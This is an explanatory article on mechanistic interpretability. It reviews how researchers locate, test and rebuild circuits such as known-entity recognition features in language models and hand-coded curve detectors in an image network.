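# Rebuilding circuits found inside neural networks as explicit components

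## What it means to rebuild a circuit as a component

Rebuilding a circuit as a component means taking a mechanism that researchers have found inside a trained neural network and building it again as a separate, named part of a model. The work grows out of mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by its internal computations. Developers choose a language model's architecture and data, but training sets its weights, often billions of numbers, and the resulting mechanisms are spread across those weights without labels. Researchers have found some of them, such as attention heads that copy earlier text and internal signals that mark whether a model recognises a name. A mechanism with one known location, input and output should be easier to inspect, log and switch off than one scattered through the network, though this depends a good deal on how language models compute.

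### How a transformer works

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each text position that every layer reads and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers affect one another only through it. Leaving out a normalisation step, one layer changes the stream x as follows:

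x → x + attention(x) + feedforward(x + attention(x))

Since each layer only adds, the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of every part so far. This makes it convenient to insert a new part, which has to take in a vector and add one back. Later layers can then use its output like any other.

Attention heads move information between positions. For each pair of positions i and j, a head computes a weight A(i,j), which is large when a "query" vector computed from position i matches a "key" vector computed from position j. It then adds to position i the sum over j of A(i,j)·W·x(j), where x(j) is the vector at position j and W is a learned matrix. A determines where information comes from, and W separately determines which information moves and in what form. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs are summed.

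A feed-forward layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (each of these is a neuron), and multiplies the results by a second matrix. Researchers often think of these layers as memories, in which the first matrix detects a pattern in the stream and the second adds the content that goes with it (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*).

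### Features, circuits and how to test them

The terms "feature" and "circuit" come from work on image networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that features are the basic elements of a network and that weights join them into circuits. A feature is a direction or a single unit in the network's internal activity that tracks some property of the input. A circuit is a set of features or units, with the connections between them, that together do an identifiable job. One circuit in their image network builds a car detector from detectors for wheels and windows.

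Single neurons often make poor features. One neuron, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A common explanation is that networks store more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them by rewriting a model's activity vector x as a sum, x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b, over a large dictionary of directions d. Its training penalises reconstruction error and the number of nonzero coefficients a. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and ideally each latent tracks one recognisable thing, but many do not. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that many features SAEs extract may be illusory or play no causal part in the model's behaviour.

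In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to find two features in Google's Gemma 2 models. A known-entity feature is active on names the model can recall facts about, such as "LeBron James", and another feature is active on names it can't, such as "Wilson Brown", a basketball player who does not exist.

Researchers intervene on such a feature to find out whether it matters. Ablation means switching off or overwriting a part to see what the model loses. For instance, ablating the copying heads in a small attention-only transformer makes the model worse at using the earlier text of its prompt. Steering means adding a chosen direction to the stream, x → x + αd, to change behaviour. Adding the unknown-name direction makes Gemma decline to answer a question about a famous player. Interchange means copying an internal value from one input's run into another's.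 For example, researchers can run a model on "The nurses", copy in the values its grammatical-number features had when it ran on "The nurse", and check whether it now gives "is" a higher probability than "are".

Ablation misses a part whose information the model also holds elsewhere, because the duplicate makes up for the loss. Steering can wrongly implicate a feature. Che and Li (2026) point out in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* that it can push a feature far beyond any value it takes on natural text, and so activate pathways the model does not ordinarily use. Interchange avoids this by using only values the model has produced, though the patched state as a whole may still be one that no real input would create. The first hazard for someone planning to rebuild a mechanism is that a feature that steers a behaviour may not be what produces it.

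### Three ways to make the part

A rebuilt component is a separate, named part of a model, designed to do a job that researchers found a circuit doing in a trained model. Much related work does not meet this definition. *Features as Rewards* (2026), for example, trains probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to predict whether a name in the model's output is a hallucination. Even an accurate and useful probe is not a rebuilt component by itself, because the model computes the same next token whether or not anyone runs the probe. A rebuilt name detector would take the residual stream or the text at the end of a name as input and output a number indicating whether the model can recall facts about that person. A later part of the network would have to use that number to determine whether the model answers or declines.

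**Hard-coding** means setting a component's weights or program by hand instead of by training. Olah and colleagues did this with a curve detector in their image network. A hard-coded name detector could be a simple list: output 1 if the name is on it and 0 if not. Anyone could check every entry. Writing the list is difficult because it must contain the people this particular model has learned facts about, and fame is only a rough guide to that. Whoever writes it would have to test the model on each name. If a nickname were missing from the list, the detector would output 0 for it, even if the model could give the person's biography.

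**Built-in wiring** puts the connections a circuit needs into the architecture from the start and leaves their contents to be learned. Where copying heads depend on information from the previous token, a designer can supply that link directly. For the name detector, the designer would add a gate, a number g between 0 and 1 computed from the stream at the end of each name, and connect it to the part of the network that produces "I don't know". How the gate should act depends on how the original circuit works. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes one account, in which declining is the default and recognition suppresses it. In that case, the gate should scale the declining signal by 1 − g. If the signal for unfamiliar names causes declining instead, the gate should add to declining when that signal is on. With either design, g may not end up representing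 recognition, because training will make it track whatever lowers the prediction error, which could be the name's language or its rarity.

**A supervised component** has its own labels or its own loss to fix its meaning. The training objective is the usual next-token loss plus a term that penalises the detector for disagreeing with a "known" or "unknown" label. Ferrando and colleagues used a workable rule for such labels, counting a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarding the cases in between. These labels become outdated if the model is still training, because a name it doesn't know in the first week may be familiar by the third.

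The best-studied models related to this third method are concept bottleneck models, which force a prediction to pass through a layer of human-chosen concepts. According to Barez and colleagues, they traditionally need a complete set of concepts in advance and lose accuracy when the set leaves out something relevant. A later variant recovers the accuracy by letting the layer carry additional information, but this also lets uninterpretable information pass through a layer that was meant to be readable.

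The methods can be combined. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a compiler, Tracr, to turn an explicit program into the weights of a transformer. It then trains a second, randomly initialized network with an added objective term for internal agreement with the compiled one. The compiled model supervises the new network, which learns its own way of carrying out the program's steps.

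### A finished model or a new one

Researchers can add any of these parts to an existing model or train a new model with the part in place. The two experiments test different things.

Because the original circuit is still available in a finished model, researchers can run both versions on the same sentence, keep everything else fixed, and attribute any difference to the swap. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) did this in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, using short Python programs that compute an attention head's pattern from the text alone. As a necessary control, they also deleted the same heads outright. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the programs did less harm than deletion only after about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. Up to that point, both did equally little harm, so the programs' good performance there is weak evidence that they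 had captured anything.

When a circuit is replaced in a trained model, the rest of the network has already developed around the old circuit. A good result therefore shows that the new component works in that network, but not that a model would learn to use such a component if it had one from the start of training.

Training a new model with the component built in tests that, but the new model has no original circuit to compare the component with. Researchers therefore need a second model as a baseline, ideally one with the same number of parameters and the same amount of computation but without the component. The other layers also adapt to the component during training. They may come to depend on it, or they may learn another way to do the same job, called a bypass, that leaves the component with little influence on the output.

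The choice of baseline can change the apparent size of an effect. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a network that lets only a few neurons be active at once. It measures readability by how well a language model, given a description of a neuron, can pick out the texts that activate it; guessing scores 0.5. An ordinary network with the same prediction loss scored 0.605, and the sparse one scored 43% higher. An ordinary network as wide as the sparse one scored 0.667, so extra width without sparsity accounts for some of the gap, but well under half.

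The two approaches also differ in how much training they need. Replacing a part in a finished model requires no retraining, while a new architecture must be trained from scratch and perform well enough to justify using it over a standard one. Zhang and colleagues report that models built to be interpretable typically do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks. Fine-tuning a finished model after inserting the part is a compromise that takes less training than starting over. It may let the other layers adapt to the part, but they may also learn to bypass it.

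### Same job, new inputs, easier oversight

However researchers build a component, they have to check whether it does the original circuit's job. Barez and colleagues give measures for circuits that also apply to their replacements. Necessity is the share of performance on a behaviour that the model loses when researchers ablate the part, and sufficiency is the share it keeps when they overwrite everything else. Small circuits rarely score perfectly on both, and the same survey estimates that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour, so even a perfect copy would have the same shortfall. What counts as the original also depends partly on method, because the circuit researchers discover varies with how they draw the network's graph, which variables they intervene on and how they measure faithfulness, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes.

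The rebuilt component also has to be tested on new kinds of input, because a detector can match the original on every test name for the wrong reason. If all the known names in the test are common on the web and all the unknown ones are invented, a detector of common names will pass. It will then fail on an obscure chemist whose papers were in the training data, and on a famous person under a rarely used name. Testing more names of the same sort will not expose the error, so the test has to include names whose frequency doesn't predict whether the original circuit recognizes them.

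The remaining question is whether the part makes the model easier to oversee, which doesn't follow from success on the other two. A supervised detector with a million learned weights could match the original on every input and be just as hard to interpret. It would still give people a labelled output to monitor, which is of some use if the model's answers depend on it. If a bypass determines the answers instead, the label can be correct for every name without helping an overseer predict when the model will invent a biography. The hard-coded list has a readable rule but fails on any nickname it doesn't include. Barez and colleagues propose measuring the benefit by how much more often people correctly predict the model's behaviour on unseen inputs with an explanation than without one.

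Making one part of a network easier to interpret can also make another part harder to interpret. SoLU, an activation function designed for interpretability, makes the neurons of a feed-forward layer compete, so that the strongest suppress the rest. With SoLU, more of the neurons each represented a single recognisable thing. But the suppressed neurons still held many overlapping features at low strength, which someone examining only the clear neurons would have missed. Barez and colleagues recount that a later normalisation step could amplify these faint signals again.

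## Checking that the model uses the mechanism: known-entity features

Before rebuilding a mechanism, a builder needs to specify what the original takes in, what it computes, and how the rest of the model responds to the result. The known-entity features show how hard this is. They matter in practice because a model that can't tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones is liable to invent biographies. Several groups have studied these features, in more than one model, and agree that they exist, but give different accounts of what the model does with them.

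### Finding the features

Ferrando and colleagues began with nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They had Gemma 2 complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by" and sorted the names into known and unknown by how many facts it got right. These labels are noisy, because a model can correctly guess the genre of a song it never saw in training, and can recall a lot about another song but not the few facts Wikidata lists.

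The researchers then looked for SAE latents that follow the labels. At the last token of each name they noted which latents were active, and gave each latent a separation score:

s = (share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active)

For unknown-entity latents, they reversed the subtraction. They computed the score separately for each of the four entity types and ranked the latents by their lowest score, because a latent that responds only to famous basketball players would score well on players but badly on films. They also discarded any latent that was active on more than 2% of ordinary text. In the smaller Gemma 2 model, which has 26 layers, the top-ranked known-entity latent is in layer 13 and the top-ranked unknown-entity latent is in layer 15.

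On 283 songs released after the model's training data ended, the known-entity latent was active on 6% and the unknown-entity latent on 53%. The unknown-entity latent was therefore inactive on nearly half of the songs, even though the model could hardly have seen them in training. Neither latent's activity correlates more than negligibly with how predictable the current token is, so they aren't simply detecting common sequences of words.

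Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of the model by adding the unknown-entity direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the question. The added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream vector. The model then declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Steering with the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about the non-existent Wilson Brown. The SAEs came from the base model, so chat training seems to have repurposed a signal that already existed.

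They also ran a test that doesn't depend on a large push. They edited every weight matrix W that writes to the stream, so that none of them could write anything along the unknown-entity direction d (a row vector of length 1):

W → W − W dᵀd

Refusals fell sharply. This is better evidence than steering that the model uses the direction, because the edit removes something the model produces itself. But the edit applies at every layer and every token, so it also removes whatever the model writes in that direction for unrelated purposes.

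In Gemma, attention heads in later layers extract facts from the last token of a name (for example, "Clippers" from "Kawhi Leonard"), and they attend to that token less when the name is unknown. Steering with the unknown-entity latent weakened this attention even for known names, so the latent may work partly by suppressing recall, which is a separate effect from producing "I don't know". The effects of steering did not transfer consistently to other models. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, the leading unknown-entity latent reduced attention significantly more than a random latent in only one of ten comparisons, and in Llama 3.1 8B, steering with the known-entity latent did not lower refusals.

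### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, described a fuller circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a stand-in for the model's feed-forward layers that used 30 million sparse features. For each prompt they studied, they drew a graph of which features raised or lowered which others. They treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the features in the original model.

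Haiku was asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model has no record of that name, and it replied with an apology and did not name a sport. A group of "can't answer" features promoted that reply. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant directly activated this group, so declining is the default. Features for unfamiliar names added to the group's activation. They also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, since the name's individual tokens and a general "first names" feature are enough to activate them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activated a set of known-entity and known-answer features, which inhibited the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".

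The intervention results mostly matched the graph. When the researchers raised the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a sport apparently at random, in one case chess. When they lowered them on the Jordan prompt, it sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical".

The most useful case for a builder is a mistake Haiku made when asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. Several known-entity and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and strongly suppressing them made the model decline to answer. The circuit had responded to a familiar name, but a correct answer required the model to recall one of his papers. A faithful copy of the circuit would repeat this error. To avoid it, a builder would have to supply a signal that depends on the question as well as the name.

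Lindsey and colleagues report some results that fit less well. Activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to make Haiku decline, and interventions generally had to be strong compared with the features' ordinary values. They concluded that they had captured only part of the mechanism. Their method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so a route like the one through Gemma's fact-fetching heads would not show up in these graphs. The evidence comes from a handful of prompts, and the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

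### Three tests at natural values

Both studies relied heavily on large artificial changes to feature values. Che and Li designed their audit to find out what the same features do at the values they take on natural text.

Their tests use matched pairs of questions. In each pair, c₀ asks about a known name and c₁ about an unknown name of the same type. Z₀ and Z₁ are the values the feature takes on the two questions when nobody interferes. Y(c, z) is the behaviour on question c when the researchers set the feature to z, with 1 for declining and 0 for answering. Averaging over pairs (written E), the natural contrast is how much more often the model declines for unknown names:

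Δ = E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)]

**Installation** copies the unknown name's value into the question about the known name, and measures how much of the contrast appears:

installation = E[Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

**Removal** copies the known name's value into the question about the unknown name, and measures how much of the contrast disappears:

removal = E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

**Rescue** needs two edits. The researchers first change the model at an earlier layer, in a way that alters both the feature and the behaviour. They leave that edit in place and restore the feature to its natural value further along. If Y_U is the behaviour under the earlier edit alone and Y_R the behaviour once they have restored the feature, then

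rescue = E[Y_R − Y_U] / E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y_U]

which is the share of the damage that the restored feature repairs.

For example, in Llama 3.1 8B the feature is a direction in the stream at the last token of the name in layer 15, running from the average for known names to the average for unknown ones. Over 400 pairs, Llama declined 120 questions about known names and 299 about unknown names, a difference of 179. Installing the unknown names' values in the questions about known names raised refusals from 120 to 280, so installation is (280 − 120)/179 = 0.89. Copying the known names' values into the questions about unknown names only reduced refusals from 299 to 287, so removal is (299 − 287)/179 = 0.07. An edit in layer 12 lowered refusals of questions about unknown names from 299 to 249, and restoring the feature in layer 15 raised them to 262, recovering 13 of the 50 lost refusals, so rescue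 is 13/50 = 0.26.

Installation measures whether the feature is enough to produce the behaviour. Removal and rescue measure whether the model depends on it, and Che and Li use the larger of these two results because each test can miss a feature that matters. Removal, like ablation, misses a feature with duplicates elsewhere, but rescue may detect it because restoring one copy may bring the behaviour back. Rescue can miss a feature that has to act together with others, because restoring it alone repairs little even though removing it does damage.

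### What the audit found

Che and Li first reproduced the steering result on 400 questions about unknown names. Using the published procedure at the low end of its strength range, they raised abstention from 33% to 79%. They counted a reply as an abstention if it gave no substantive answer because of uncertainty, inability or a doubtful premise. The keyword matching used by Ferrando and colleagues would have put abstention under steering at 92%. Che and Li's classifier is stricter because it counts a reply that hedges and then answers as an answer.

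They then set the unknown-entity latent to fixed values at the last token of the name only. On natural questions, its score never went above 31.7, and 95% of values were below about 16. Setting it to 15.5, a high but natural value, moved abstention from 37.0% to 38.5% (a change of 1.5 points, 95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting it to 117.8, which is far outside the natural range but is the level that the published steering reaches, raised abstention to 49%, a gain of 12 points. The published procedure, which writes at every token from the name to the end of the prompt, had added 46 points. Much of the steering effect therefore seems to come from writing to the tokens after the name, although the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different questions from the same pool.

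The known-entity latent did no better on a test with nicknames. Gemma answers more questions about a video game correctly when the question calls it "Battlefield Play4Free" than when it calls it "BFP4F". Over 500 such pairs, the common name improved accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole stream vector from the common name's last token into the question with the rare name recovered 10.6 of those points. Copying only the known-entity latent's value recovered none, so that value isn't what makes the common name work better. This doesn't show that a recognition signal is elsewhere in the vector, because the whole vector also carries the game's identity.

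The table gives the results of the three tests. For comparison, it includes results for a set of 147 SAE features for grammatical number, across six layers of a much smaller model. For that set, the behaviour is the model's preference between verb forms.

| Feature tested | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
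| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Subject–verb agreement set, Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The two published latents account for little of the contrast, but 148 pairs were too few for the audit to measure their share precisely. The interval for installing the unknown-entity latent runs from −0.10 to 0.34, and the interval for removing the known-entity latent runs from 0 to 0.39. A latent could still account for a third of the behaviour, so the audit does not prove that the latents do nothing.

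The agreement set isn't a fair comparison either. It has 147 features where each entity test has one, its paired inputs differ only in grammatical number, and its outcome is a continuous score instead of a count of refusals. It does show that the tests can return numbers close to 1 when a set of features really carries a behaviour. In a second control, closer to the entity case, setting a direction for refusing instructions in Gemma to a natural value at a single token raised refusals by 29 points, so edits of this size can change what the model does.

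The results for the two known–unknown directions are harder to interpret because they are opposite. In Llama, the direction's natural value is almost enough to produce declining, but removing it at that token has little effect. Duplicate signals elsewhere would explain this, as would later layers compensating for the loss, which other researchers have seen after ablating attention heads. In Gemma, removing the direction's natural value eliminates more than half of the contrast, but installing it produces only about a quarter, so something else apparently has to be present too. A builder would therefore conclude that a single number could drive declining in Llama but not in Gemma.

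Che and Li also found that how one writes a feature value into the model affects its behaviour. For the agreement set, they compared adding the SAE's own directions to the stream in the required amounts with searching for a change that makes the SAE read back exactly the requested values. The search matched those values far more closely but did worse on behaviour, with installation at 0.80 instead of 0.95 and rescue at 0.56 instead of 0.88. Later layers read the stream, not the SAE, so a rebuilt component could output the correct feature value and still fail because the vector it adds to the stream is wrong in other respects.

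One more result helps reconcile the audit with Ferrando and colleagues' weight edit. Refusals fell by 5 points when Che and Li zeroed the instruction-refusal direction at one layer and one token, and by 45 points when they removed it from every layer and token. The weight edit also acted throughout the model. An entity direction might therefore matter a good deal across the whole model but look unimportant at the last token of a name, which is the only place the audit tested it.

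### Detecting and controlling

A direction that detects a state may not control the behaviour that goes with it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onward, a linear classifier separated the two groups with an AUC of 1.000. (AUC is the probability that a random invented item scores above a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The difference between the groups' average activity separated them just as well. But when the researchers added that difference to the model's residual stream, the model declined less often and made up more answers.

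The perfect separation depends on test items such as Norlandia, which sounds invented. In Che and Li's replication, the two published latents reached AUCs of 0.87 and 0.75 on the real Wikidata names that the model did not recall. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, looked for the same pattern in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model, and got 0.81 from the best single latent and 0.89 from a linear classifier. Galeone and colleagues have evidence that the signal reflects more than strange spelling, since one attention head in Gemma also separates obscure real things from common ones almost perfectly. Still, a builder should expect a detector to make errors on the names that matter most in practice, those of real people the model has learned little about.

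Galeone and colleagues summarise the gap between detecting and controlling as the angle between a detection direction and a refusal direction. They built each direction from the model's output vocabulary, taking the average vector for words that open one kind of reply minus the average for words that open another. The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees, and it stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models. This stability may reflect the word lists more than the models, because the lists behind the two directions share "I", "The" and "It". If the vectors for different words were perpendicular and equally long, that overlap alone would produce a cosine of 0.11. A second comparison avoids this problem by using the detector built from average activity. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06, which is also close to a right angle.

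The researchers warn against using the angle to predict whether a behaviour can be steered. Many directions detect invented names equally well, and two of theirs were nearly perpendicular to each other, so there is no single detection direction to measure from. They could easily steer whether Gemma wraps its output in code formatting, yet a detector built from activity was nearly perpendicular to the controlling direction there too. Llama 3.2 1B has much the same angle as Gemma and declines every question about an invented thing. Geometry may still have a narrower use, since Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found in *Look Before You Steer* that SAE directions with many close neighbours tend to need a smaller push.

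Galeone and colleagues also tried to build a gate, which makes theirs the closest of these studies to an actual rebuild. The gate read the output of one feed-forward layer, projected it onto the detection direction, and used the result to adjust attention in later layers. They tried nine versions, and none changed the model's behaviour. They attribute this to the small difference between invented and real items in a single layer's output, which is about 0.01, compared with about 50 for the total accumulated over all layers. These figures are hard to reconcile with their own layer-by-layer breakdown, in which each of the last eight layers adds between 5 and 7, unless they took one measurement before a normalisation step and the other after it. The gate may also have failed because late attention has little effect on the model's answers, which barely suffered when they switched off attention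 from layer 17 onward in a separate experiment. Whichever explanation is right, a gate that reads the accumulated stream has a better chance of working than one that reads a single layer's contribution.

Mixing the detection and refusal directions worked better than either the gate or the activity-based detector. When the researchers steered with the detection direction rotated 15 degrees toward the refusal direction, refusals rose from 40% to 73% on obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% on plausible invented facts. The model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. Each invented group had only 30 questions. The result suggests that recognition and declining need an explicit link, and that a specification has to describe that link separately from the detector.

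Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, traced the decision to answer or decline in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using several kinds of unanswerable questions. They scored each question by comparing the model's preference for the best answering word with that for the best declining word, before it produced any text. To find the parts responsible, they attached a trainable gate to every attention head and feed-forward layer, then applied pressure to open all the gates and, separately, to close them. They counted parts whose gates resisted the pressure as part of the circuit.

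The circuit contained a median of 5.2% of the heads and feed-forward layers, spread across many depths. Parts that favour answering were mostly in earlier layers, while those that favour declining came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision, so the models still preferred to answer 27% of the unanswerable questions. Amplifying the declining parts up to threefold cut these wrongful answers from 30% to 20% on the questions in that experiment but raised wrongful refusals from 32% to 42%, so the models declined more often without getting better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

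A small classifier that used each part's contribution separately was correct 12.2 points more often than the model's own final score, apparently because adding the contributions loses information that the separate parts hold. Nguyen and colleagues studied unanswerable questions in general, many of which don't involve unfamiliar names. Their circuit therefore doesn't show how the model recognises names specifically, but it does show that many components can lie between a detector and the word "unfortunately".

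### A recogniser in two parts

SAEs show that a recognition signal exists but not how the model computes it. A forum post, *Localising recognition*, describes an attempt to find the computation in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. It started with only five familiar phrases, including "George Bush", "hot dog" and "real estate", and five unfamiliar ones, including "Shark car" and "Time swing". The search used three phrases of each kind, and the check used the other two. A single neuron in the first layer was active on all the familiar phrases and nearly inactive on the unfamiliar ones.

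One attention head in the same layer supplies much of that neuron's input. On a familiar pair of tokens the head attends almost entirely to the previous token, and on an unfamiliar pair it spreads its attention over about five tokens. The post proposes that the model checks three things:

1. The current token often ends a two-token phrase.
2. It matches the token before it, which shows up as focused attention.
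3. The previous token often begins such a phrase.

If all three hold, the neuron's input is high. This mechanism has named parts and a stated rule, and we can use it to predict its failures. The head's matching matrix is too small to store every pair exactly, so the head should sometimes match two tokens that never occur together.

To test the account, the post turns the rule into a filter on the model's weights and uses it to search for pairs that GPT-2 should recognise. The search takes under a second and needs no text. It finds "Tom Brady", "Hillary Clinton", "Chicago Tribune" and "Final Fantasy", none of which were among the ten starting phrases. False hits such as "electrical flowers", "Samsung Davis", "Pope Anna" and "Heavy Dad" are also common on the printed list, though the post gives no error rate. More importantly, the post reports no ablation, so there is no evidence that later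 layers use this neuron to recognise anything. A commenter also objected that one could probably get a similar list by giving the model random first tokens and letting it predict the second.

The job is also narrower than the one Ferrando and colleagues studied. "Hot dog" is familiar because the two words often occur together, which is different from a model being able to give Tom Brady's date of birth. The rule also doesn't cover longer names or nicknames with no fixed second word. The post is a good pattern for writing a recogniser of set phrases, but it doesn't show how to write one for people the model can recall facts about.

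### What a builder can specify

The labelling rule is the safest entry in a specification, since it defines the job without assuming anything about the mechanism. Reading from the last token of a name, in the middle layers, is also fairly safe, because that position carries enough information to separate known from unknown names well above chance in every model these groups tested for it. The output should be a graded number instead of a yes or no, because known-entity features were weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan, and rounding both up to 1 would discard that warning.

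The specification should not name a single latent as the mechanism, because a replacement needs evidence that the model relies on that latent at natural values, and this evidence is weak for both published latents in Gemma. A builder also can't take the strength of the connection from steering experiments, which used values several times larger than any the model produces on its own. To make the new part affect the model as the old one did, the builder needs targets measured through installation, removal and rescue, with a record of the layer, tokens and writing method used to obtain them. Targets from one model don't carry over to another, as the opposite results in Gemma and Llama show.

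It is still partly unclear how recognising a name should affect the answer. Having recognition inhibit a default refusal is a reasonable design for a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the traced circuit and most of the interventions support it. In Che and Li's samples, Gemma 2 2B answered about two-thirds of the questions about unknown names, so in that model either the default is weak or something overrides it. The builder therefore has to choose between copying Gemma's circuit and improving on it. A gate that made Gemma decline every unknown name would be more useful than the original circuit, but it would fail any test of whether it does the same job. One way to build such a gate is to train it with its own labels, but its designers should then compare it with the behaviour they want rather than with Gemma's.

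The specification also has to allow for a mechanism spread across layers and tokens. Recognition may build up over several layers, affect how later heads attend to the name, and influence the decision to answer through dozens of parts at later tokens. A new component at the last token of the name would then replace only some of the mechanism and leave the rest active. To find out how much it would replace, a builder can repeat the removal test on more and more tokens and layers at once, and compare the effect with that of removal at a single site.

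## Writing the mechanism by hand: curve detectors and attention programs

The known-entity features provide a good labelling rule but no settled account of the mechanism behind it. Researchers had a far more complete account of a small group of neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and used it to hard-code the neurons by writing their weights by hand. In a more recent example of hard-coding, Hayes and colleagues had a language model write short programs to take over part of the work of attention heads.

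### Reading the curve algorithm from the weights

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. Each neuron takes a weighted sum over a small patch of the previous layer's output, and the network applies the same weights at every position p in the image:

output(p) = max(0, b + Σ w(k,d) · input(k, p + d))

The sum runs over the neurons k of the previous layer and the offsets d within the patch. Activity in neuron k at offset d raises the output if w(k,d) is positive and lowers it if w(k,d) is negative.

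The curve detectors are ten neurons in an early layer. Each responds to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation, and together they cover the full range of orientations. Olah and colleagues worked out from the weights how the network builds them. Filters in the first layer respond to edges at particular angles. The next layers combine these edges into lines and small "early" curves, which the curve detectors then combine. The weights from an early curve detector to a full one in the same orientation form a 5 × 5 grid in which the positive weights lie along an arc, so the full detector adds up evidence for short curves tangent to the arc at each point. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc, so a curve that bends the wrong way suppresses the response.

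The same pattern of weights recurs for each orientation, rotated to match, so anyone who understands one orientation more or less understands the rest. This symmetry, which few circuits in language models have, reduces the work of understanding the circuit's roughly 50,000 parameters by a factor of about 50.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used this algorithm to build an artificial version. One of them set the weights from his understanding of the algorithm, without looking at the original weights. In his talk slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes the result as a rebuild of hundreds of neurons over five layers, in which a small Python program fills in the weights. Someone checking the component can read that program instead of 50,000 separate numbers.

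### How close the copy came

To compare the two versions, Cammarata and colleagues drew synthetic curves and measured how strongly each neuron responded. The artificial neurons' responses approximated those of the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is good evidence that the algorithm is enough to detect curves, but weaker evidence that InceptionV1 uses it, because there is more than one way to detect a curve. The weights themselves are better evidence that InceptionV1 uses this algorithm.

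Drawn curves are also an easy test. The companion article, *Curve Detectors*, lists the ease of generating them as one attraction of studying these neurons. Photographs are harder, and the handwritten neurons did not handle variations in colour and texture as well as the natural ones do. A plain description of a curve detector also leaves out that the natural neurons respond more strongly when the two sides of the curve differ in colour, and slightly more strongly when there are lines perpendicular to the boundary. Olah and colleagues did not understand the role of many smaller weights they found leading into the curve detectors. Some of these weights may provide the robustness that the handwritten neurons lack. If so, the handwritten program captured the main algorithm but left out some of what the natural neurons do.

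There is little evidence on how well the network performs with the artificial neurons put back in. Nanda, in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, recounts that the researchers inserted the hand-coded neurons and "(mostly)" recovered the original performance. He gives no figure and warns that image models are outside his expertise. His open problems include how much performance a hand-coded version can recover and whether it can handle colour. The lack of a control matters more than the lack of a figure. InceptionV1 has roughly 10,000 neurons, and switching off ten of them might barely reduce accuracy, so the recovered performance needs to be compared with the network's performance when the curve detectors are deleted. Deleting even one part can do visible harm in this network, though. When Olah's team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the model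 misclassified animals that faced right.

Later work has made it less clear what a hand-written copy of the curve detectors should reproduce. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find curve detectors that the original family of neurons lacked. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) treats both the neurons and the SAE features as fragments of one continuous code for a curve's orientation. The ten neurons sample the range of orientations coarsely and leave gaps. SAE features fill most of these gaps, but each feature covers only a narrow range of angles. A method that lets a group of directions be active together recovered all the orientations as a single connected block.

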